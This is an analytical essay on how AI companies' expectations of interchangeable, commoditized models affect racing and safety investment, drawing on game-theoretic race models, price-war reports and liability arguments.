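# How AI firms race when they expect interchangeable models instead of a decisive prize

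## What it means to expect interchangeable models instead of a decisive prize

Companies that develop artificial intelligence disagree about what they are competing for. Some act as if the first firm to build a sufficiently advanced system will win a decisive prize, meaning a large and lasting advantage. Others expect rival models (the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude) to become so alike that buyers choose by price. These firms plan to earn their money from advertising, cloud computing, cheap access or the products built on top. Much of the writing about an "AI race" is about firms chasing the prize, and the usual worry is that they will skimp on safety work (the research, testing, safeguards, security and monitoring meant to prevent harm from a model or product). It is less clear how far that worry applies to firms that don't believe in the prize.

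Two hypothetical firms, Summit and Staple, each have a new model ready for release, and each firm's safety team asks for one more month of testing. Summit believes it is racing for a $2 trillion prize and thinks the delay would cut its chance of winning from 30% to 28%, an expected loss of $40 billion. Staple expects rivals to match its new model within months whatever it does. It expects the model to add $200 million to its $500 million in monthly sales, and it keeps a quarter of sales as profit. Waiting a month would therefore cost Staple $50 million, plus whatever it has to spend to win back customers who leave in the meantime.

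The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why people disagree. Staple stands to lose 1/800 as much as Summit by waiting. However, its $50 million loss would be two-fifths of its monthly profit and is close to certain, whereas Summit's loss is a guess. Staple also faces the same choice with every release.

Racing here means developing or releasing models faster than a firm would choose if its rivals were bound to the same pace. A firm can race while wishing it didn't have to. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, supported a pause in AI development, but only if several well-funded labs in more than one country stopped on the same conditions. A firm can also race without a prize to win. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with over 100 expert contributors, describes Staple's exact problem,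 in which a developer that holds a model back for extra tests risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor.

### How identical goods lose their profit

Commoditization occurs when buyers come to treat rival products as interchangeable, so that price decides sales and margins shrink. The simplest account of it is Bertrand competition. In the Macmillan economics textbook's description, firms with the same costs sell identical products, each firm sets a price, and every buyer chooses the cheapest.

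AI labs usually sell the use of their models by the token, a fragment of text. Running a trained model to answer requests, known as inference, uses chips and electricity, so each extra token has a cost. Suppose two labs can each produce a million tokens for $1, both charge $2, and customers buy 100 million such batches a month. Each lab sells half of them and makes a profit of $50 million. If one lab drops its price to $1.99, it takes the whole market and makes $99 million, while the other makes nothing. The other then cuts its price to $1.98. The price cuts stop only at $1, the marginal cost, because below that a lab loses money on every token. The result is the same with two firms or more.

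At $1, both labs recover the cost of running their models but none of what they spent before the first sale, including training and pre-release testing.

Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that inference comes unusually close to the textbook conditions for price competition. Several labs stay at the frontier with models that perform alike, their costs are similar, they can all sell everywhere, they can change prices freely, and routing software lets customers switch providers easily. The paper also calculates how much revenue labs would need to make up for thin margins with volume. At a 5% net margin, recouping $4–8 trillion of infrastructure spending over five years would take $16–32 trillion of revenue a year, and the upper figure is about a quarter of world GDP.

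Real firms escape the paradox easily, though, as Narayanan and Kapur grant. INOMICS's *Economics Terms A-Z* gives the two standard reasons. A firm with lower costs can take the market and still make a profit, and buyers seldom see rival goods as identical. Capacity also matters, because the lab that cuts its price to $1.99 gains the whole market only if it has enough chips to serve it. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects scarce computing to keep the labs' margins high, but Narayanan and Kapur think the scarcity will pass.

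Recent price cuts fit the textbook picture of commoditization, but on their own they are weak evidence for it. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) reports that in July OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens, and from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens. In OpenAI's own comparison of quality and cost per task, Luna at the old price would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. But costs fall too, and a firm whose costs fall as fast as its prices keeps its margin. Lower prices also increase use, as *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) points out about the same price war. Separate evidence is needed to show whether the models themselves are converging.

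### Who earns where

*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), by Geoffrey Gertz and Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, divides the industry into infrastructure, models and applications. It helps to split infrastructure further into chips and cloud. Chip companies such as Nvidia supply the hyperscalers, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which run very large data centers and rent out computing. Models run on that computing, and applications are products built on models, such as coding assistants, search tools and companion chatbots.

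Whether cheap models hurt a firm depends on what it sells. A complement is a product that makes another more valuable, so a firm gains when a complement to its product becomes cheap, as carmakers gain from cheap fuel. Models are a complement to chips. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst points out that Nvidia can offer powerful open models at low cost because its main aim is to sell more chips, and that this could put pressure on Anthropic's prices.

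Advertising platforms are in a similar position. They make money from people's attention, and AI helps them hold it and place ads better. Such a firm gives up little revenue by releasing open weights, which means publishing a model's trained parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. Meta did this for years with its Llama models.

Other firms do sell models, but expect to sell them cheaply. They offer an API, a paid connection through which other software sends requests to the model. Analysts told Jiang (2026), in *AI for less*, that companies in China were rushing to capture market share by discounting. DeepSeek is the best-known low-price seller. *AI价格战愈演愈烈，入场壁垒也在下降* (李) cites the investment bank Jefferies as putting the blended price of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model at 20 cents per million tokens, 74% below the previous version. Followers can keep up partly through distillation,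 or training one model on the outputs of another, which lets them copy some of a leader's capability cheaply. Sapiens AI of Singapore had raised only about $20 million in total when its model entered a ranking of the world's top 14 in September 2026. Jefferies cautions that building the very best model is still expensive, even though entering the market has become cheap.

Hyperscalers can profit from whichever model a customer picks, because the models all run on computing they rent out. But they want to do more than rent out computing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a June 2026 interview that the company had turned down "easy money" from selling raw computing to new AI labs. According to 卜's *微软CEO深度访谈*, Microsoft was reserving its scarce chips for cloud customers, its own research and high-margin products such as GitHub and Microsoft 365.

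Application companies buy models as an input, much as a bakery buys flour, so they benefit from a price war among suppliers. The older software firms among them, such as Salesforce and SAP, also hold the business records that an AI system needs to be useful.

Frontier labs are the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability available. Those that depend mainly on selling their own models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have the most to fear from commoditization. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the startup Mill, described the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models as "existential". Narayanan and Kapur argue that the labs can escape this risk by becoming application companies themselves. A customer can swap one model for another in an afternoon, but moving years of stored conversations, documents and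 custom workflows is much harder. Most of OpenAI's revenue has long come from ChatGPT rather than the API.

These categories overlap. Google trains frontier models, rents out computing, sells office software and runs the world's largest advertising business, so a fall in the price of models hurts its model business and helps the other three.

### The case for the prize

AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, and a lab whose systems could do most of it might improve them faster than any rival could copy them. A lead of a few months could then become permanent. A lab that takes the dangers seriously would rather hold that lead itself than let a careless rival hold it.

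Some firms have staked their business on this reasoning. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's filing to offer shares to the public. On this reading, the company's business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Mowshowitz also concludes that the company won't slow down on its own. Narayanan and Kapur consider such a breakaway highly implausible, but they accept that if it happened, it would make the industry's current economics largely irrelevant.

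### Expecting it, gaining from it and saying it

A firm may expect commoditization, benefit from it, or announce it, and these don't always go together. A frontier lab's managers might privately expect it and dread it. Nvidia gains from cheap models whatever its managers believe. Public statements are also often sales talk. *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* (Millward, 2026) reports that Nadella described models as "an input" on a July 2026 earnings call. This view is convenient for Microsoft, which sells everything around the model. In *A Change in AI Strategy*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) wrote that models had reached commodity status, which investors in software companies also have reason to welcome.

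Such statements also matter in politics, because a firm's view of where the value lies may shape which rules it wants. Lawmakers are considering model-level regulation, which puts duties on a model's developer rather than on particular uses of the model.

What a firm builds is better evidence of its expectations than what its executives say, and many firms are hedging. In November 2026, an employee wrote in Microsoft's *From model choice to your durable advantage* (2026) that "every organization now has access to the same frontier models". The same week, the company announced seven models of its own in Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026). Microsoft may be training models in-house to spend less on suppliers, or as insurance in case the best models turn out to matter a great deal. It's hard to tell which from outside the company.

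Even a small doubt that models will be interchangeable can make delay much more expensive. Suppose Staple's managers are 99% sure they will be, but accept Summit's numbers for the remaining 1%. One percent of $40 billion is $400 million, eight times what the month costs Staple in ordinary sales. The doubt can therefore outweigh the lost sales, unless the firm is so far behind that a month makes no difference to its chances of winning the prize. Few companies are likely to hold purely one outlook or the other.

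### What competition could squeeze

"Safety" covers several activities, and competition may press on each in its own way.

Researchers on catastrophic risk study questions such as how a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or how developers might lose control of an advanced system. A firm pays for this work up front, but the benefits go mostly to outsiders. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a standard market failure, in which companies have too little reason to prevent harms that fall on third parties.

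The main burden of pre-release testing is time rather than money. Staff measure dangerous capabilities and run red-teaming exercises, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The extra month in the Summit and Staple example is for this kind of work.

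Running safeguards are the filters, monitoring and user checks that operate while a model is in service. They add to the cost of each request, so they are part of the marginal cost in Bertrand's model. If a filter accounts for two cents of the $1 that a million tokens cost, a lab that drops it can charge 98 cents, and a rival that keeps it can't match that price without losing money. A developer that releases open weights can't ensure that the safeguards stay in place, since anyone with enough skill can remove them.

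Product safety means protecting users from harms such as bad medical advice or unhealthy dependence on a chatbot. Competition might both cause these harms and reduce the resources firms put into preventing them. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of models tuned to sound warm, which became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs. The models' benchmark scores stayed about the same, so a buyer comparing scores would not have noticed the change.

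Security means protecting customers' data from leaks and a model's weights from theft. Business customers insist that firms protect their data, but they have less reason to care about the weights. A firm that expects its model to be worth little in a year may not care much about the weights either, even if a thief could use them to do serious harm.

Customers differ in how much of this they will pay for. Gertz and Kilcrease expect governments and businesses to be more cautious buyers than consumers, who often can't see the risks. When a company uses a model only internally, for instance to target ads, there may be no outside customer to ask questions.

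### The question and three answers

Expecting interchangeable models may ease the pressure on safety, or it may shift that pressure to speed, cost and distribution. One view is that firms race less when there is no prize to win, which some formal models of races support. Another is that firms still lose business if they are slow or expensive, so they hurry their releases and cut whatever customers don't pay for. A third view is that a decisive lead for one company is dangerous, and that the wide spread of models is the safeguard against it.

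## The view that firms race less when there is no prize to win

A firm that cuts corners to finish first presumably expects to gain something by it. If it thinks rivals will catch up within months whatever it does, it has less to gain and would lose less by taking more care.

The formal version of this argument goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The report models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Taking more precautions therefore makes a team's project safer but less likely to finish first.

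Armstrong and colleagues use a number called enmity, e, to measure how much a team minds losing. At e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster, and at e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins. Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, and all n teams choose the same safety level s, which is the chance that the winner avoids disaster. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, where μ is the highest skill a team can have. Beating a rival is worth s × e to the team, so its expected gain is seε/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, so its expected loss is ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), and teams choose full safety if that number is 1 or more. With three teams and μ = 1, full enmity gives s = 1/3, so the chance of disaster is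 two in three. If enmity falls to 1/3, every team chooses full safety.

Enmity in the report mostly means hostility between teams. But a firm that expects every lead to be brief also has little reason to mind coming second, so the result seems to apply to commoditization too.

However, interchangeable models also mean that the teams are close in skill. When every team knows every other team's skill, the most skilled team always wins, and it chooses safety s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and e is enmity, or how much worse it is for a team if a rival succeeds instead. (The runner-up would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ to overtake the leader, and it has no reason to do so if it gets at least as much, (1 − e)s, from letting the leader succeed.) With a lead of 0.4 and full enmity, the leader's safety is 0.4, and halving both the lead and the enmity leaves it at 0.4. So commoditization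 makes this leader safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

### Evidence from biologists

Economists have measured a similar race in science. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The biologists deposit these structures in a public database that grades each one on objective measures of quality. More teams work on the proteins that are expected to bring more citations. Hill and Stein found that scientists finished proteins near the top of the range of expected citations more than two months faster than those near the bottom, and that the quality of the structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

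The link between promise and poor quality was weaker among publicly funded groups whose mission is to map many kinds of protein and who care less about publishing first. This suggests that the link is not only due to promising proteins being harder to solve. In a separate survey experiment, researchers who believed a project was very competitive said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks.

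This is good evidence that people rush more when the reward for being first is larger. However, the reward doesn't have to be very large for them to rush. Hill and Stein's earlier paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), found that these contests are not winner-take-all, and that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish. Scientists think the consequences of losing "are catastrophic when they're probably not", Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025). If AI executives make the same mistake, they could race hard even if models really are interchangeable.

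The mapping groups are also an odd stand-in for a company selling cheap models. They had public money and no customers to lose.

### Does AI have a finish line?

Two law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI offers no lasting prize. They are mainly answering American politicians who want light regulation in order to beat China, but much of their argument also applies to companies. AI development has no endpoint like the Moon landing, which ended the space race. One company's advances also spread to its competitors. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI said little about how it had built o1, its first reasoning model, but the release in September 2024 showed competitors that the approach worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later.

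In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) explain why it is cheap to follow the leading developers. Performance improves slowly as developers add computing, so the last step to the frontier costs an enormous amount, while a model slightly behind costs far less. They also cite an estimate that better training methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance about every eight months. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 DeepSeek trained a better one for just over $5 million, not counting the research that led up to it. Goldstein and Salib put followers about six months behind the leaders and conclude that any period of monopoly pricing will be short.

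A leader might still keep its position through network effects, which occur when a product gets better as more people use it. Facebook had this advantage. Goldstein and Salib doubt that AI labs have it, because labs now improve their models mainly by having them practice in virtual environments that engineers build, and depend less on user data.

Even a clear military lead can be short-lived. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. But the arms race with the Soviet Union continued for decades afterward, so the example fits poorly with the view that races stop when leads become temporary.

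I find two gaps in the case against a finish line more serious.

 

One gap is recursive self-improvement. Arbel and Tokson accept that a system able to improve itself might give its owner a durable lead, but only if the improvement is exponential. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let competitors catch up. But as with Staple, even a small chance that they are wrong could be enough reason for a firm to hurry. The other gap is that Goldstein and Salib analyze only the market for models and set aside what a firm might gain by also owning chips or data centers. A company that expects models to become interchangeable could still see a prize in chips or data centers.

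Arbel and Tokson write that without the race mentality, "normal competitive pressures would continue to hold", and firms would take time for tests and safeguards "if only to avoid liability". This prediction depends a good deal on liability law being strong enough to make firms careful.

### How much of the race is the prize?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to calculate how much a prize speeds labs up. Each lab in the model divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the lab chooses how much goes to capability research. Capability research moves the lab through a takeoff period, which begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

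A catastrophe, such as a loss of control, could destroy every lab's business at any point. Safety knowledge builds up over time and makes each later stage less dangerous. A slower lab therefore knows more when it reaches the dangerous stages, but it also spends more months in them. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge matters more than the longer exposure, so delay reduces risk.

Each lab tries to maximize its payoff:

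U = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

H is the total hazard that the labs accumulate, so e^(−H) is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. T is the number of months the lab takes, and r is the monthly discount rate, so the second factor shrinks as T grows. B is what a surviving lab is worth whether or not it wins. Π is the value of the prize, and p is the lab's chance of winning it.

That chance depends on timing, and the contest sensitivity, κ, sets how much. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. If κ is zero, the winner is random regardless of speed, and if κ is very large, the first lab to arrive almost certainly wins. Gan uses 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by 2.5. The last quantity is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, π = Π/(Π + NB), where N is the number of labs. With three labs and a prize worth 3B, π is one half.

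Now suppose three labs are level and one considers delaying by a month. It has a one-in-three chance of a prize worth 3B, plus B for certain, so its stake is 2B. Waiting lowers its chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. That loss is worth 0.05B, or 2.5% of its stake, and discounting takes off another 0.25%. The lab will wait only if the delay improves its chance of survival by at least 2.75%.

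But the lab is responsible for only a third of the industry's hazard, so its delay does a third as much good as a delay by all three. Gan uses V, the "value of a month", for the hazard that a month's delay removes when every lab slows down. V has to reach three times 2.75%, or 8.25%, before a single lab will wait. For any number of labs, they stop slowing down where

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The first term, 0.75% here, covers discounting and the fact that each lab ignores most of the benefit to others. The second, 7.5%, comes from the contest between labs. A common rule would delay all the labs equally and leave their order unchanged, so the industry as a whole should accept a month of delay whenever V is above r, which is 0.25% here. A racing lab accepts that delay only when V is above 8.25%, a threshold 33 times as high.

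Gan's results for different versions of the race are as follows.

| Case | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest half as decisive (κ halved) | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| No reward for speed (κ = 0) | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
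| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Taken at face value, this result strongly supports the view that firms need a prize to race. Without a reward for speed, three self-interested labs with no agreement between them go almost as slowly as they would under a common rule.

However, the inputs come from a scenario rather than from data. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026 that offers these numbers "for the sake of example". Gan then picked the value of κ that makes labs spend half their computing on research. We therefore can't use the model to measure how strong the real contest is. It does show that discounting and indifference to others' losses wouldn't be enough to explain why labs raced this hard if the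 danger were this great.

The prize also matters less when the danger is lower. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and a common rule when full speed carries a 75% risk, but 69% when full speed carries a 25% risk. Those figures assume that the contest is removed before labs start counting all the hazard they create. If labs start counting it first, removing the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap in the high-risk case and 20% in the low-risk case.

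### What interchangeable models would change

Commoditization could lower κ in Gan's formula, because a head start is worth less if customers can easily switch to a later model. It could also lower π, if the prize shrinks relative to what labs earn anyway. Because only the product of κ and π matters, halving either one lowers the risk by the same amount, to about 49%.

It is less obvious that π would fall, because price competition also reduces ordinary profits, which are part of B. π falls only if the prize shrinks by a larger proportion than B. If B halves while the prize stays the same, π rises from one half to two thirds, and the hurdle for a month's delay rises to 10.75%.

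Cheap models may also bring in more competitors. In Gan's model, the hurdle is 5% with two labs, 8.25% with three and 10.6% with four, because each extra lab is another rival to take the prize from and leaves every lab responsible for a smaller part of the hazard. (A model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which Gan cites, also has fragmentation pushing resources toward speed.)

Gan doesn't combine these changes, but their joint effect follows from the formula. If the prize stays at 3B, κ halves to 0.0375, and the number of labs rises from three to six, the first term doubles to 1.5%. The prize share falls to one third, so the contest term is 0.0375 × 5 × 1/3, or 6.25%. The new hurdle is 7.75%, only slightly below the original 8.25%. With three labs still competing, halving κ would have cut the hurdle to 4.5%.

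Six may be too many, because a company that only distills other firms' models isn't really competing to finish the takeoff period first and adds little danger at the frontier. The calculation also assumes that six labs share the same total hazard that three did. If each new lab adds its own hazard, the hurdle falls much further, to about 3.9%, but there are then twice as many sources of danger. Interpolation between Gan's results suggests that each lab would spend about 6% of its computing on research and that the chance of a catastrophe would still be roughly two in three.

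Firms also disagree about whether there is a prize, so perhaps only some of them would slow down. Gan's results on unilateral restraint suggest what might happen then. If one of the three labs cuts its research share to 10%, the other two lower theirs from 50% to 46%, and the risk falls from 75% to 68%. If all three made the same cut, the risk would fall to 52%. When one lab nearly stops, the risk is still 57%. A voluntary pledge to go slower wouldn't hold in this model, because each lab would gain by breaking it. The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 doesn't limit speed.

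### If labs published everything

If every lab published its capability findings immediately, there would be no contest. The labs would all work from the same frontier and share any progress, so none could get ahead.

Publication would also correct for labs ignoring the hazard they create for others. A lab working privately gets the whole benefit of its earlier arrival while adding a third of the industry's hazard. With a shared frontier, its research brings everyone's arrival forward by only a third as much, so the benefit is again in proportion to the hazard. Gan shows that labs would then slow to the same pace as under a common rule, with no need for enforcement.

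Open-weight releases are far from this, because a company can publish a model's trained parameters without disclosing how it made them. Companies also release models after a delay. A lab that had a model working six months before releasing it would have a six-month head start, which at Gan's value of κ multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.6. Gan adds that labs keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again, and that published findings reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out.

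### Racing without a prize

Labs in Gan's model slow down because they face a 75% chance of losing everything at full speed, and they have little reason to accept that risk once the prize no longer depends on speed. Firms that think the danger is small have less reason to slow down. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 10%, a month's delay is worth only 0.63% to labs that spend half their computing on research. That is below the 0.75% they demand even with no contest, so they would spend more than half. A common rule would still slow them down, so they are racing even without a prize.

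In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk of catastrophe were 5% to 10%. Gan thinks the risk should be higher if a full-speed takeoff happens. But firms act on what their managers believe, and managers who doubt that AI will produce a decisive prize may well also doubt that it will produce a catastrophe.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a more direct reason to doubt that a race needs a prize. In its model, two firms earn profits continuously, with no prize at the end. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a rate β. A safety threshold rises at a steady speed g, where 1 is the fastest the firms can go. If the leading firm is above the threshold, a disaster may end both firms' profits at any time. The risk from racing is denoted λ.

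When λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. When it is above (1 − g)α, they can settle into keeping pace with the safety threshold, and always racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between these two values, either outcome is possible. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

The low-risk case is less damaging to the view than it looks, because both firms would earn more from racing than from going slowly, even if they could make a binding agreement. Neither is going faster than it wants to. In the middle range of risk, firms can get stuck in a race because each races if it expects the other to, even though both would be better off going slowly. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where λ is 0.9, the race continues because the leader earns slightly more by racing (0.3448 for each unit of its starting profit) than by slowing down until its rival catches up (0.3396).

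The top of this range depends on α, which is how much a firm's profit grows when its own model gets better. If buyers stop paying for improvements, α falls and the firms race in fewer circumstances. If buyers switch each month to whichever model is slightly better, there is no lasting prize, but α could still be high.

### The customers missing from the model

The most important limit of Gan's model is that customers bring in no revenue. When speed earns no reward, the three labs put a third of a percent of their computing into capability research and serve customers with nearly all the rest for four and a half years. None of them loses a sale to a competitor with a newer AI model, because the payoff doesn't include sales, as Gan acknowledges. Gan's model can therefore show what happens when a race for a prize ends, but not whether a race for current sales replaces it.

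A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), does include customers. It examines whether extra computing for safety should come out of customer services or capability research. But it models a single lab under a regulator, so customers have no rival to switch to.

In the three-lab race, the contest makes a month's delay cost each lab 2.5% of its stake. For labs to race just as hard with no prize, the missing term, lost sales, would have to cost them the same amount. A rough calculation for Staple, the hypothetical seller of cheap models, gives a much smaller figure. Staple makes $125 million a month in profit, and waiting a month costs it $50 million. If it expects that profit to last forever, its business is worth $50 billion at Gan's discount rate, so the delay costs only 0.1% of the business's value. With three firms like Staple, the hurdle would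 rise from 0.75% to 1.05%, a much smaller effect than the prize has.

That assumes a very long future, which is strange for a firm to expect when its product is becoming a commodity. If Staple expects only two more years of profit, its stake is $3 billion, and the same $50 million is 1.7% of that. The hurdle is then about 5.75%, higher than the 5% in Gan's race between two labs for the prize. The hurdle would be higher still if the customers who left didn't come back.

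## The view that competition without a prize moves the pressure to speed and cost

Firms like Staple have a simpler reason to hurry than a decisive prize, which is that customers leave. On a second view, this is enough to squeeze safety work even if every manager in the industry expects leads to be brief. The argument has four premises:

- Safety work costs time or money.
- Buyers can't see most of it.
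- Much of the harm it prevents would fall on other people.
- A firm that lags behind its rivals loses sales now.

If all four are true, a firm that does more safety work than its rivals bears the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit, so it will do less than it would if its rivals had to do the same. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a result in which every company invests less in safety than it would prefer and their relative positions stay much the same.

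Waiting a month costs Staple $200 million in sales. Suppose $150 million of that would go to rivals and the other $50 million is new spending on AI. If every firm waited, Staple would lose only the new spending, and the delay would cost it $12.5 million in profit instead of $50 million. Now suppose a month of testing would save Staple $30 million in later refunds and repairs. The testing is worth doing if every firm does it, but not if Staple does it alone. Staple's competitors could all be in the same position even if none of them believed in a prize.

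### How well the premises hold

Some safety work also makes a model easier to sell, such as training it to follow instructions and invent fewer facts. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on product quality, and concludes that fierce competition should lead firms to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident. But it also argues that leading companies neglect research on rare catastrophes, and cites reports of firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. The premise that safety is purely a cost therefore applies to a narrower set of activities, such as blocking questions about pathogens with a filter that few customers would miss.

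Buyers, especially businesses, can also judge models better than the argument suggests. A bank that wants a model for customer service can try it on thousands of old queries, write reliability terms into the contract and leave after a bad failure. The threat of leaving is stronger when models are interchangeable, because switching is easy. A good record is also one of the few ways for a firm to stand out when rival models cost the same and do much the same things.

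But the bank checks for what matters to its own business. It can measure how often a chatbot misstates a fee, but not how hard the developer looked for signs that the model could help someone build a weapon. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers keep to themselves much of what they know about safety problems during development and their models' results on internal tests. A firm can't easily earn a reputation for careful work if nobody outside can see that work. It can lose its reputation after a disaster, but that comes too late to prevent the harm.

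The premise about harm to others refers to the market failure that Bengio and colleagues describe. This failure is worst when harms are spread across many people, arrive late or are hard to trace. When someone uses a model to make a fake sexual image of another person, the harm falls on the victim and isn't reflected in the developer's accounts or the product's price.

Liability law could make the firm bear that cost. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of a race for a decisive advantage, finds that well-designed private liability would deter unsafe releases even when the danger is existential. Current law may not do this. Bengio and colleagues say it is uncertain whether existing liability rules suit AI, partly because model developers, application builders and users share responsibility for harm.

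Liability is also limited, because a court can't take more from a firm than the firm is worth. Suppose a month of testing would cost Staple $50 million and remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100 billion disaster. The testing would prevent $100 million in expected harm, twice its cost. But if Staple expects only two more years of profit and is worth $3 billion, its expected liability is only $3 million, far less than the cost of testing. Firms with thin profits are the least able to pay for a catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest in the kind of market this view describes.

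The last premise, that firms that fall behind lose sales now, depends on how alike the models are. If buyers can't tell rival models apart, few will switch to a slightly newer one, so a month's delay loses a firm few sales. Speed matters most when models are similar enough to swap easily but different enough for buyers to notice an improvement. As models converge further, the pressure should shift from releasing sooner to cutting running costs. Firms would then have less reason to rush testing before release and more reason to cut safeguards that add to running costs, such as filters and monitoring, though whether firms with thin margins do cut these is an empirical question.

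### Who pays to prevent everyday errors

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) formalizes the objections about reputation and business customers. It considers one provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to run chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or the agency pays the fine. The provider bears none of this directly. The analysis covers everyday errors like this one but not catastrophes.

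The provider moves first and decides how much to spend on safety training. It then bargains with each agency over a fee. The agencies choose how much safety training to add themselves, and finally compete for customers. An agency's cost for each unit that it sells is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b measures how much errors add to that cost. The amount of the agency's own safety data is k, the amount of the provider's is n, and β sets how quickly errors fall as data grows. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general data suits each agency's task less well than the agency's own. If ρ is one half, 10,000 of the provider's examples are as useful as 100 of the agency's.

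Tsoy finds that the agencies invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, which lets it take customers from the others. The agency counts those customers as a gain, but for the industry as a whole they are only a transfer. Lower costs are therefore worth more to a single agency than to the industry, by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

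where m is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, is how interchangeable their services are. With five agencies and γ at 0.9, the factor is about 4.3. If β is 1, each chatbot then has about twice as much safety data behind it as would be best for industry profit.

This supports the objection that competition can encourage safety, but only in comparison with firms that coordinate to maximize their joint profit. Adding competitors can weaken the incentive for safety, because each agency then sells less and so saves less by preventing errors. With the same values of γ and β, going from two agencies to five cuts the safety data behind each chatbot by about a fifth, as long as the agencies do some of the training themselves.

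The provider, meanwhile, may invest too little. Its safety training helps every agency, but the provider has to bargain for a share of the benefit. Suppose it charges a subscription and bargaining gets it half of the gain. With ρ at one half, it supplies only a quarter of the safety data that would maximize industry profit. Together, the agencies would pay more for a safer model, but each bargains alone. Frontier labs are in the provider's position, so the shortfall is in the safety training that everyone else builds on.

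Tsoy also sketches a market with several providers. An agency can threaten to take its business elsewhere, so fees fall. Investment in safety stays the same, because the threat changes how the agency and the provider divide the gains, not how much an extra unit of safety is worth. If this held for real labs, it would seriously undermine the view that price competition reduces investment in safety.

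However, this result depends on switching being difficult, because otherwise price competition drives the providers out of the market. Commoditization removes obstacles to switching, so I would put little weight on the result where models are interchangeable. Tsoy also finds that when agencies run an open-weight model instead, total investment in safety is generally lower, because no provider pays for training that benefits all the agencies.

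In the model, liability rules can also fail to raise investment. If a government moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider recovers the cost through higher fees and nobody's investment changes. Adding new liability raises investment if training can prevent most of the errors. If it can't, investment may fall, because the extra cost shrinks the whole business.

### More firms and a fixed pool of resources

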